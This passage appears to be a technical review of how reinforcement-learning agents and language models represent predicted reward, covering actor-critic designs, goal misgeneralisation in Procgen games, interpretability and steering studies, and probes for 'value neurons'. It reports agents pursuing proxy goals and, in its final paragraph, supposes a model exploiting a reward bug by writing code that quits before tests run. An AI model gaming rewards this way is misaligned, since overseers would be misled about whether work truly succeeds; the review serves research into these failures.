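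When PPO's critic was trained with MICo, the separate actor captured 60.4% of the available level information, up from 52.3%. The screens contained no more level information than before, so the actor was apparently extracting more of it. The difference is only about two standard errors, but it suggests that a critic can influence both what a separate actor sees and what it learns to extract.

The paper can't test for transfer in PPG or DCPG, because both are designed to train the actor's torso to predict returns. It also covers only on-policy algorithms, which learn from data collected by recent versions of the policy. SAC learns from a large store of older experience, so a change in its behaviour would alter its training data more slowly. Its actor also learns by adjusting its actions to raise the critic's scores, so knowledge can pass more directly from critic to actor. The balance between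 the two explanations could therefore be quite different in SAC.

### How a critic can steer a separate actor

The critic influences data collection, even though the baseline lemma shows that a baseline doesn't change the average policy update. Garcin and colleagues attribute the influence to the critic's role as a baseline, but their agents also use the critic's predictions in place of later rewards (with λ = 0.95), and errors in those predictions do change the average update.

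Even a critic used only as a baseline can affect which policies the agent passes through during training. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* gives an example with two equally common environments and two actions. The better action earns 1 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, while the worse action earns 0.9 in the easy environment and 0 in the hard one. Once the policy nearly always picks the better action, a critic that can't distinguish the environments predicts the average, 0.6. The worse action then has an advantage of +0.3 in the easy environment, and the better action has an advantage of −0.4 in the hard one. With a critic that can distinguish the environments, these advantages would be −0.1 and 0.

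In the paper's simplified setting, both critics eventually lead to the best policy. But the agent learns from individual updates rather than their average. Each update changes the policy and therefore what the agent does next, so two agents with different critics can have very different experiences. This supports the claim that critics influence data collection. It gives less support to a stronger claim by Garcin and colleagues, that some critic objectives may prevent the actor from reaching the best policy. That would require another source of bias, such as the predictions that replace later rewards, or too little training time.

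*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* then tests the effect in larger agents by giving the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary number that identifies the level. On Procgen, again with 200 training levels, a critic with a separate output for each level raised the average score on 600 unseen levels by 40.8%. Another design, which rescales the critic's features for each level, raised it by 21.2%. The gains varied a lot between games. With separate outputs, the score on BossFight rose from 4.44 to 8.97, while the scores on Heist and Plunder fell slightly.

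In BipedalWalker, where a simulated robot crosses uneven terrain, the same change raised the average return on new terrains from 90.7 to 190.4. Making an ordinary critic five times larger did not have this effect. When the actor also received the terrain number, performance collapsed on both training and new terrains.

Giving level information to the critic therefore helped, but giving it to the actor as well did harm. This is consistent with how separate PPO networks specialise, with more level information in the critic and less in the actor. It also shows that changing only the critic can greatly affect how an actor generalises. But the paper does not measure how much information about returns the actor holds, so it can't confirm that the same process caused the 37% rise.

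### Why value distillation needs varied data

Removing the value loss from the actor's torso improved PPO's scores, yet PPG and DCPG, which use value distillation to train that torso to predict returns, score higher still. They also make four times as many value updates to the torso as shared PPO. With the settings in the paper, shared PPO makes 768 updates over 32 batches, and PPG makes 3,072 in the auxiliary phase that follows those batches.

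Garcin and colleagues attribute the difference to the data in each phase. A PPO batch has 16,384 steps, and PPG's auxiliary phase uses 32 such batches together, or 524,288 steps. If an episode lasts 50 steps, a PPO batch averages fewer than two episodes per training level, and the auxiliary phase averages about 52. A network can fit the returns from one or two episodes by recognising particular screens, but features that predict the return in many situations are more useful when there are 52 episodes collected by a series of different policies.

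The paper tested this by reducing PPG's auxiliary data from 32 PPO batches to 16, 8 and 1. The actor's level information increased mainly because of the additional updates, whatever the amount of data. Its return information and its scores increased only when distillation used large, varied batches. The paper concludes that PPG benefits from learning return information that holds across levels. This is plausible and fits the lemma, but it is an inference, because the experiment measured total return information without separating the level-specific part.

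PPG's results also show that the limit on the generalisation gap is a poor guide to which agent will do best. PPG's separate actor kept 75.5% of the available level information, compared with 52.3% for separate PPO, yet PPG scored higher on new levels. Separating the networks also does not always reduce the actor's level information. In PPG, the share rose from 70.0% with a shared torso to 75.5% with separate ones, and in DCPG it hardly changed.

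Training the actor on additional objectives shows more clearly that its return information and its performance can vary separately. The table shows the results of Garcin and colleagues adding different methods to the training of PPO's separate actor.

| Addition to the actor's training | Share of return information | Share of level information | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 52.3% | |
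| MICo | 98.6% | 84.7% | Generally worse |
| Advantage prediction | 96.9% | 53.2% | No noticeable change |
| Dynamics prediction | 62.6% | 61.3% | Little change in PPO, better in PPG and DCPG |
| Altered copies of the images | 89.1% | 54.3% | Better |

MICo gave the actor nearly all the available return information and much more level information, but generally made it play worse. Advantage prediction, which is central to Raileanu and Fergus's DAAC, made no clear difference. Altered images helped without increasing the share of return information in the actor.

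Dynamics prediction reduced the actor's share of return information from 94.1% to 89.5% in PPG and from 92.3% to 80.9% in DCPG, yet both algorithms' scores improved. Garcin and colleagues suggest that what the actor learns to predict matters less than whether the resulting features work across levels. If so, return prediction is one useful way to train an actor's features, but encoding more information about future reward does not necessarily help the actor obtain more of it.

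## Game-playing agents whose policy and value heads follow different goals

Researchers can test directly what an agent is trying to reach by moving the rewarded object. Measuring how much the network encodes about the return doesn't show this. In training, reward often comes together with something else, such as a particular wall or corner, and an agent can score equally well by heading for either. If researchers then separate the two, the agent's route shows which one it was following.

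In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran this test on several Procgen games. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent has learned to follow a proxy, something that accompanied reward during training but doesn't always do so elsewhere.

### Moving the coin

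In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

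The agents didn't ignore the coin completely. They missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it.

Two other games produced different proxies:

- In one maze game, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, so it was mostly following colour.
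- In another, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

The second case is especially relevant to reward prediction. Keys bring no reward themselves, but when chests are plentiful, each key means more reward is probably coming. An accurate critic would therefore predict a higher return after the agent picks one up. The agent may have been following something that predicted return in training, but Langosco and colleagues compared the actor with the critic only in CoinRun.

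### The critic favours the wall, the actor keeps moving right

An agent that runs past the coin to the end wall might still want reward, if it has only ever received reward beside that wall. Knowing where its critic predicts the most reward helps distinguish such an agent from one that is indifferent to reward.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The critic predicted a much higher return at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the prediction. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin sometimes stood out too, so it may have had a small effect.

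They tested the actor by making the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. If it had been trying to stay where its critic predicted the most reward, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. This is good evidence that the actor was not using the critic's predictions to choose its actions, but weaker evidence that the two had stable, conflicting goals. Training episodes ended when the agent reached the coin, so neither had been trained on what lies beyond the wall, and the test shows how each extrapolates to an unfamiliar situation.

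The critic's predictions respond to the end of the level, so its features encode that information. The result doesn't show whether the policy uses it too. The agent behaved as though it were pursuing rightward movement, not the coin or a high predicted return.

### How can one torso produce two proxies?

According to the implementation details that Langosco and colleagues give, the actor and critic each had their own layers on top of a shared convolutional torso, so both proxies came from the same image features.

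This is possible because each head can weight those features differently. Suppose the torso has a feature that is 1 when the agent is just to the left of the end wall and 0 when there is no wall ahead. The value head predicts a return of 9 plus the feature's value. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, a return of 9 is correct for a state about 105 steps before the coin. The policy head gives the feature no weight and always scores "right" 3 points higher than "left", so the agent moves right with 95% probability if these are the only actions.

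| Position | Wall feature | Predicted return | Probability of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the level | 0 | 9 | 95% |
| Just left of the wall | 1 | 10 | 95% |
| Beyond the wall | 0 | 9 | 95% |

Only the first two situations occur in training, and both heads handle them well. Moving right is correct in both, so only the value loss trains the network to distinguish them, as with the backgrounds in Ninja. Beyond the wall, the predicted return falls, but the agent keeps going.

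A real CoinRun policy also has to jump and avoid enemies, so it must use many other features. Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different inductive biases in the actor and critic: each tends to learn a different solution when several fit the training data. The example shows one way the disagreement could arise, but their experiments didn't trace the two proxies through the torso. They also didn't include an agent with separate networks, which would have shown whether sharing brings the two proxies closer together.

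### Tracing the value prediction back to its features

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input, or each feature inside a network, contributes to a particular output, so researchers can apply them to the actor and critic separately even when both use the same torso. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) includes an early example, with separate maps of the screen regions that affected an Atari agent's actor and critic.

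In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied attribution to the features of a CoinRun agent trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Its actor and critic shared every layer except the last, which had one output for the value and nine for the action scores. For a hidden layer with activations a, the contributions to an output F are

(∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα) ⊙ a

The integral averages the gradient of the output as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, and ⊙ multiplies each activation by its average gradient. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual output and the output when all the activations are zero.

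Suppose that a coin detector and a buzzsaw detector are both at 1, and the value output is 0.95 + 0.03 × coin − 0.10 × buzzsaw, which equals 0.88. Suppose also that the score for jumping is 2 × buzzsaw, which equals 2, and the other action scores are zero. The coin then affects only the value, while the buzzsaw affects both the value and the action.

Hilton and colleagues focused on contributions to the predicted value and grouped them into a small number of features that detected coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left and other objects. Coins usually raised the predicted value and hazards usually lowered it. In one frame, the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and the estimated chance of completing the level fell from 94% to 85%. The error was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

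To check that these features affected behaviour, they edited the weights of the next layer so that it no longer responded to one of them. They then tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed by hitting each type of hazard.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
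| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Feature for enemies moving left removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The policy evidently uses features that Hilton and colleagues found through their effect on the value. The edits were also quite specific, since removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent hit many more buzzsaws but not more enemies. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right in the third row may be partly due to enemies changing direction. Making the buzzsaws invisible caused far more failures than removing the feature, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

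But the edit also made it harder for the policy to detect buzzsaws, so, as with the feature for the right-hand door in the earlier maze, the result doesn't show that the policy uses predicted return. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the prediction without changing the policy's ability to detect buzzsaws.

### Does the critic value the coin?

Hilton and colleagues found that coins raised the predicted value, whereas Langosco and colleagues found that coins had no discernible effect on it. The two groups tested different agents and also measured different things. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin and a long wall always appear together at the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the predicted value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and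 its prediction in training would be the same.

The two networks would give different predictions for a coin in the middle of a level, where the first would add 1 point and the second 3. A network that responded only to the wall would add nothing, which is roughly what Langosco and colleagues observed. Attribution on normal levels can therefore show what contributes to a prediction there, but not what the critic will value when the coin is somewhere else. The agent that Hilton and colleagues published also tends to run past coins that are not at the end of the level, so a positive contribution from the coin was a poor guide to what the actor would do.

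The features also depend on the training levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, it seemed to memorise them, as the Ninja agents had. The features it used to predict value responded to irrelevant background objects. The agent completed nearly all of its training levels but only about 62% of new ones.

### Steering a mouse through a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed an agent's features to control where it went. They studied one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a mouse that gets a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze.

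Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere and looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork in the path. They conclude that the agent had several goals and that the influence of each depended on the situation.

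One of these distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which seemed to affect the mouse's choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. This would be odd if the mouse were choosing the path with the higher expected return, because discounting depends only on the number of steps. But they are less confident about this distance than about the number of steps. The effect of straight-line distance was absent or reversed in four of the 13 networks trained with different cheese locations.

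Eleven channels about halfway through the torso, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations covering the maze, tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was in a different place changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed it in only 11%. The channels therefore affected the mouse's choices mainly through the position of the cheese.

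When Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to +5.5, the mouse often went towards the corresponding part of the maze, but this control was only partial. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average probability of taking each step on the direct path to the target was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a pause or detour only about 1.3% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

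A "cheese vector" is the network's activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector from the activations as the mouse moved made the mouse much less likely to take the path to the cheese, and in many mazes had the same effect as hiding the cheese. If the vector represented how much the mouse wanted cheese, adding it might have made the mouse seek the cheese more, but it did not. A vector calculated from one maze also worked in others, but only when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. The vector therefore seems to represent the cheese's location more than a general desire for cheese.

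These experiments show that the policy both encodes and uses the position of the cheese, and the mouse's behaviour supports the claim that cheese is one of the things it pursues. But a rewarded object is not the same as reward, and Mini and colleagues measured how their changes affected action probabilities, not predicted return. The channels are in the shared torso, so changing them could affect the value head as well. A useful follow-up would record the predicted return while redirecting the mouse. If the prediction rose as the mouse approached an artificial target, the actor and critic would both be treating the target as cheese. If it didn't, they would be following different goals, as they did in CoinRun.

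### Keys before the gem

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, which summarises a more recent master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, extends this work to a game with several targets. In Heist, the agent has to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) before it can reach a gem and get the reward. A PPO agent trained for about 800 million steps went to the blue key first 93% of the time in a maze without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem.

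Probes identified the agent's current target from the torso's features with up to 99.3% accuracy. Their accuracy fell to 76.8% in the second-to-last layer and to chance in the last. Probes for the direction the agent should move were most accurate in the second-to-last layer, at 67.3%. The network therefore seems to compute the target first and then a direction.

Most channels in this agent responded to every target, but at different levels, whereas the cheese channels specialised in one object. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end, as the agent collected the items. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit.

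The study then changed these activations:

- Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made the agent go to the green key first 94% of the time, as though it had already collected the blue one.
- Subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52% of the time, which the study could not fully explain.
- Setting the activations for particular regions to zero made the agent avoid those regions, even though the paths were still open. In the cross-shaped test maze, this redirected it every time.

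The last result is the most reliable because zero is within the normal range for these activations. The added offsets push the network into states it doesn't normally enter, and they may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one it normally uses.

These features probably also predict return, although the study examined them as markers of the agent's target, not as part of its critic. An agent with fewer items left to collect is closer to the reward, so the rising activations would help a value head make accurate predictions. If so, the policy uses a reward-predictive feature, but it seems to use it to keep track of the agent's progress. When the activations were raised artificially, the agent behaved as though it had reached a later stage of the game and went for the next key. This doesn't suggest that the agent was trying to raise the activations or the return they predict.

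## Reward prediction inside language models, with and without a critic

A language model can also be the actor in reinforcement learning. Each action is writing the next token (a word or part of a word), and the observation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. In training on mathematics or code, a program usually checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. An answer may be 5,000 tokens long, in which case the model takes 5,000 actions and receives a single reward.

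Turning a reward into an advantage requires a baseline. A critic can provide one, but many language models now learn without a critic. Even so, researchers can often predict from a model's hidden layers whether its answer will earn the reward.

### Where the baseline comes from

In the usual PPO setup, the critic is a second language model whose final layer outputs a predicted return instead of token probabilities. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the critic completely separate weights so that its updates wouldn't partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. A new critic makes its largest errors at the start, when a language model's torso has already learned from a huge amount of text. Game agents face little of this risk because their torsos usually start with random weights.

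Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, estimate that a separate critic roughly doubles the memory and computation that training needs. A value head on the policy's own torso adds almost nothing by comparison. Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, represents each token with 2,560 numbers, so a linear value head would add only 2,561 weights. But the policy and value head would then share a network, as in the earlier sections, and the value loss would change the layers that choose the tokens unless a stop-gradient blocked it.

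Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no learned critic. The model answers the same problem several times, and the average reward becomes the baseline. If three of eight answers are right, the baseline is 0.375, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which gives +1.29 and −0.77. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero.

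GRPO and its variants are now among the most widely used methods for training on checkable answers, according to Choi and colleagues. PPO with a separate critic is still used, for example in the open-source project Open-Reasoner-Zero. Companies with closed models seldom publish such details, so this mainly describes open research. GRPO has no value loss that could interfere with the policy loss or train the model to predict reward.

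GRPO's drawback is that it spends many answers on each problem. For a budget of B answers with m answers per problem, Choi and colleagues show that the covariance of the policy gradient is

Cov(ĝ) = (1/B) · Σ_w + (m/B) · Σ_b

Σ_w measures how much gradients vary between answers to the same problem, and Σ_b how much they vary between problems. A budget of 512 answers covers 64 problems at eight answers each, or 256 at two each. Going from eight answers per problem to two makes the second term a quarter as large. But the formula assumes the baseline is already known, and an average over only two answers is a poor estimate of it.

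### POISE, a baseline from the policy's own states

Choi and colleagues get the baseline from a small probe on the policy's hidden states. Their method, POISE (policy optimization with internal state value estimation), trains Qwen3-4B as follows:

1. The model answers each of 256 problems twice, and a program marks the answers.
2. For each answer, the training code copies the activations of a middle layer. It averages them over the last ten tokens of the prompt and, separately, over the last ten tokens of the reasoning. It also records the model's average entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, over the whole answer, the reasoning and the final answer.
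3. A linear probe turns these 5,123 numbers into a predicted reward between 0 and 1.
4. The prediction from the second answer becomes the baseline for the first, and the other way round.
5. The policy trains on the resulting advantages with PPO's clipped objective.
6. The probe trains on the new answers and a store of recent ones, learning to predict each answer's reward from the numbers for the other answer to the same problem.

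Suppose the first answer is right and the second wrong, and the probe predicts 0.7 from the first and 0.5 from the second. The right answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and the wrong one gets 0 − 0.7 = −0.7.

The swap in step 4 is necessary because a baseline must not depend on the action, and here the action is the whole answer. Without the swap, a perfect probe would predict 1 from the hidden states of every right answer and 0 from those of every wrong one. All the advantages would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. In a test on seven mathematics benchmarks, the full method raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 25.8 to 50.1. A version without the swap, which also sampled only one answer per problem, reached 40.7.

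No gradient from the probe reaches the policy. POISE's published algorithm updates the probe and the policy in separate steps. It copies the activations during a pass through the model that PPO needs anyway, then fits the probe by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The policy update contains only the clipped objective. POISE therefore works like a shared network with a stop-gradient in front of the value head, and the probe affects the policy only through the advantages.

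The information the probe reads must therefore come from pretraining or from training the policy. In this respect the model resembles the Procgen actors that held information about returns without a value loss of their own.

### Does the probe match a full-sized critic?

Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic by training both on the same 4,096 examples and testing them on new problems. They measured how well their predictions matched the model's average reward over eight answers. On one set of mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe had the higher correlation in 18 and the smaller average error in 16. The models included GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 30 times the size of Qwen3-4B.

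However, the critic received only the problem, while the probe also received information from an answer that the policy had already written. This probably explains much of the probe's lead. In a separate experiment on similar problems, a probe on the prompt's hidden states alone had a correlation of 0.57, lower than the critic's 0.68. The small number of examples may also have hurt the critic, since it had to adjust billions of weights.

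Comparing complete training runs is more relevant to practice. The table gives each method's average score over 17 benchmarks in mathematics, code, logic and other subjects. All methods used the same number of answers per update.

| Training method | Source of the baseline | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | Reward of the other answer | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | Average reward of eight answers | 56.75 | 47.96 |
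| PPO | Separate critic | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | Probe on the other answer's states | 58.10 | 49.92 |

The comparison with RLOO best isolates the probe's effect, because both methods sample two answers per problem. Replacing the other answer's reward with the probe's prediction added 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.6 for OLMo. The lead over PPO was smaller, at 0.9 and 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the probe can replace a critic while using much less compute, but it only weakly suggests that the probe trains a better policy.

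The probe's error also increased only slightly as training changed the policy and raised Qwen's average reward from about 0.45 to 0.65. The probe keeps learning from new answers, which helps it stay accurate.

Much of the probe's accuracy could come from general signs of uncertainty, so the model need not have a dedicated estimate of its reward. The entropy measurements alone gave a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the hidden states during reasoning and 0.83 for everything together.

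### Value neurons

If a model did have such an estimate, it might be concentrated in a small part of the network. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such an estimate in the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They call the numbers that best predict reward "value neurons", but stress that the name is only an analogy to biological neurons.

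The probe is a small neural network that takes one layer's hidden state and predicts the reward. Like many critics, it learns to match the reward at the last token and, at every earlier token, its own discounted prediction for the next token.

Xu and colleagues tested the trained probe at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a problem the model later solves gets a higher prediction than one it fails. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

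They then pruned the probe by adding up the sizes of its weights on each input, meaning each number in the hidden state, and removing the inputs with the smallest totals. The AUC stayed about the same, and sometimes rose slightly, when they kept less than 1% of the inputs. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, 1% is about 36 of the 3,584 inputs. The result held for several model sizes, for the Llama, Phi and Gemma families, and for problems in science, code and instruction following as well as mathematics.

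The test shows that a few units are enough for the probe, but other units could hold the same information. There was also only a modest amount of information to preserve. Across four models and two benchmarks, the pruned probes had an average AUC of 0.67, even with the best amount of pruning chosen for each. Question length alone gave 0.62, perhaps because harder problems tend to be longer, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. By the end of the answer, the probes' AUC was mostly above 0.8.

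### What happens without them

Xu and colleagues then zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The unaltered model got 75.2% of them right.

| Layer | Without value neurons | Without the same number of random units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
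| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

The same treatment left factual recall largely intact. The paper concludes that the units are specifically tied to reward. The effect on reasoning is striking, but it has other possible explanations.

One possibility is that the selected units have unusually large activations. Qwen models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each layer uses it. If one unit has an activation of 99 and the rest of the hidden state has a length of 14, the total length is about 100. Setting the large unit to zero leaves a length of 14, so the rescaling makes every remaining unit about seven times larger than it would otherwise have been. This could severely disrupt later computation, whatever the large unit represented. Random units would be a poor control because few of them would have large activations.

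Xu and colleagues partly tested this by removing four other kinds of components that earlier research had found to be unusually large or influential. In layer 2, the most damaging of these removals lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for removing the value neurons. But they ran these controls only in layer 2, where removing value neurons did the least damage. They still list large activations as a possible confound, and they leave open whether the probe would pick the same units if the model wrote a new set of answers. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that they say improved their understanding of the results.

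Another possibility is that the units matter for language processing in general. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) uses a few prompts and no reward probe to identify small sets of "keystone neurons" whose removal made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapse completely. Removing random neurons from the same kinds of modules did only limited damage, and removing neurons with large weights did more but didn't reproduce the collapse. So a small set of units can be essential to a model even if it wasn't selected for predicting reward. It would be useful to know how many value neurons are also keystone neurons.

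Factual recall survives the ablation, but this is weaker evidence against general damage than it seems. If the ablation ruined 6% of reasoning steps, recalling a fact in one step would still work 94% of the time, but a 20-step solution would survive only 0.94²⁰ = 29% of the time. That alone would lower a score of 75% to about 22%, close to the average in the table. A fairer comparison would use equally long tasks that don't require the model to judge its own progress, such as copying or translating a long text.

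As with the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun, removing a unit shows that the policy needs something the unit carries, but that may not be the predicted reward. Steering these units, which Xu and colleagues propose as a next step, would be a better test. If researchers could raise or lower the predicted value while leaving mathematical ability intact, they could see whether the model gave up sooner, checked its work more often or changed its approach.

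### Dopamine neurons

In animals, dopamine neurons become more active when a reward is better than expected and less active when it is worse. Xu and colleagues looked for units in language models that respond the same way as an answer develops. They calculated the prediction error as the change in expected reward from before each paragraph to after it. If the chance of a correct answer rises from 40% to 75%, for example, the error is +0.35. A second probe learned to predict these errors from the hidden state, and pruning again showed that a small share of the units was enough to do so.

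In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the activity of one unit in the fifth layer peaked when the model found a crucial step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dropped when the model made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. These are selected cases, however, and in the 7-billion-parameter model the average rank correlation between predicted and actual errors across layers was only 0.28, even with the best of four thresholds for which errors to include.

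The probe's predictions were still useful. At the end of each paragraph, Xu and colleagues had the model write four possible continuations and kept the one that the probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, this solved 72.3% of MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% when the continuation was chosen at random and 67.3% for the best alternative method, which used the model's own estimate of whether the continuation was right. Because an outside program made the choice, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it writes normally.

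The paper also reports that setting 20% of the value neurons in earlier layers to zero shifted the dopamine neuron's peaks and dips, while removing a random 20% of the other units had little effect. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of unit form a reward circuit. If removing 1% of the value neurons can stop a model from reasoning, removing 20% should disturb almost anything that tracks the progress of its reasoning.

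### Value information without a value loss

There is a theoretical reason to expect some reward information in a policy even if it never had a critic. Training often penalises a policy for moving too far from the model it started as. The ideal policy under such a penalty is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where x is the problem, y an answer, r its reward, π_ref the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as soft actor-critic's rule for choosing actions, so comparing the policy with the starting model reveals which answers earn more.

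It doesn't show how much reward to expect on the problem as a whole, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, as with logits. So a policy could follow this rule perfectly without any estimate of value in its hidden states. Real training is also far from the ideal. When Xu and colleagues chose between continuations using the change in log probability from the starting model to the trained one, they solved 63.5% of the problems, fewer than by choosing at random.

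Pretraining is the more likely source of the value neurons. Xu and colleagues trained value probes on Qwen-2.5-7B before reinforcement learning and on two models that other researchers had trained from it, PPO-Zero with PPO and SimpleRL-Zoo with GRPO. The table shows the overlap between the selected sets of units, measured as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either.

| Share of units kept | Expected by chance | Base model and SimpleRL-Zoo | Base model and PPO-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero |
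|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.723 | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.362 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.236 |

In the last row, each set has about 36 units, so an overlap of 0.283 means that the two sets share roughly 16, compared with fewer than one by chance. Many of the units that predict a correct answer after reinforcement learning therefore already did so before it. The models trained with PPO and GRPO overlapped with the base model by about the same amount, so a critic seems to have made little difference to where this information is located.

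Large activations could inflate these numbers too. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so units with unusual activations usually stay where they were, and a probe might select them in all three models. Large activations could also inflate the overlap between datasets. In a 14-billion-weight model, the top 1% of units for grade-school mathematics and for science questions had an overlap above 0.6, so about three quarters of the units in each set were shared. The shared units could reflect a general estimate of success, or they could be units that any probe would select.

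Even if value information exists before reinforcement learning, the training may strengthen it. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) studied a language model that moves through mazes, before and after training with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that also has no learned critic. The study analysed a direction in the model's hidden states related to valence, meaning how good or bad things are, and measured how much a set of value-related variables added to predictions of the return still to come. Their share of the explained variance rose from 0.033 to 0.376 when the model received reports of its coordinates, and from 0.037 to 0.301 when it received numbers showing its reward. The model's behaviour also came to depend more on the direction.

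This is the clearest sign so far that reinforcement learning can make return more predictable from a language model's features even when training includes no value loss, but it comes from a single training run. The comparison used matched mazes before and after training, but the trained model takes different routes through them. As with the Procgen actors, a better player may have more predictable returns, so some of the increase in predictability could come from the change in behaviour.

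### Predicted success or predicted reward?

In POISE and the value-neuron experiments, the reward for each answer depends only on whether it succeeds. Apart from discounting, the value of a partial answer s is then

V(s) = 1 × P(correct | s) + 0 × P(wrong | s) = P(correct | s)

The discount hardly matters because Xu and colleagues use γ = 0.99999. Even 1,000 tokens before the end, the value is 99% of the probability of success. A unit that predicts whether the answer will be right would have the same activity in every example as a unit that predicts whether it will earn reward. No probe trained on these examples can tell the two units apart, however accurate it is.

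A model that can tell when it is likely to fail can check a calculation or try another method, even if it has no representation of reward. The value neurons were partly in place in the base model, before any reward for correct answers, which favours the interpretation that they predict success rather than reward. Predicting success on coding or instruction-following tasks doesn't help to separate the two, because reward there also depends on meeting the task's requirements.

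To tell whether a unit tracks success or reward, researchers need cases where a wrong answer earns the reward. Suppose a coding environment has a bug that gives the full reward of 1 to any program that quits before the tests run. A model trained in this environment then gets a hard problem that it could solve honestly 20% of the time. If it starts to write a program that quits early, the chance of a correct solution falls to zero and the expected reward rises to 1. At that point, a unit that tracks success should become less active, while one that tracks reward should become more active.

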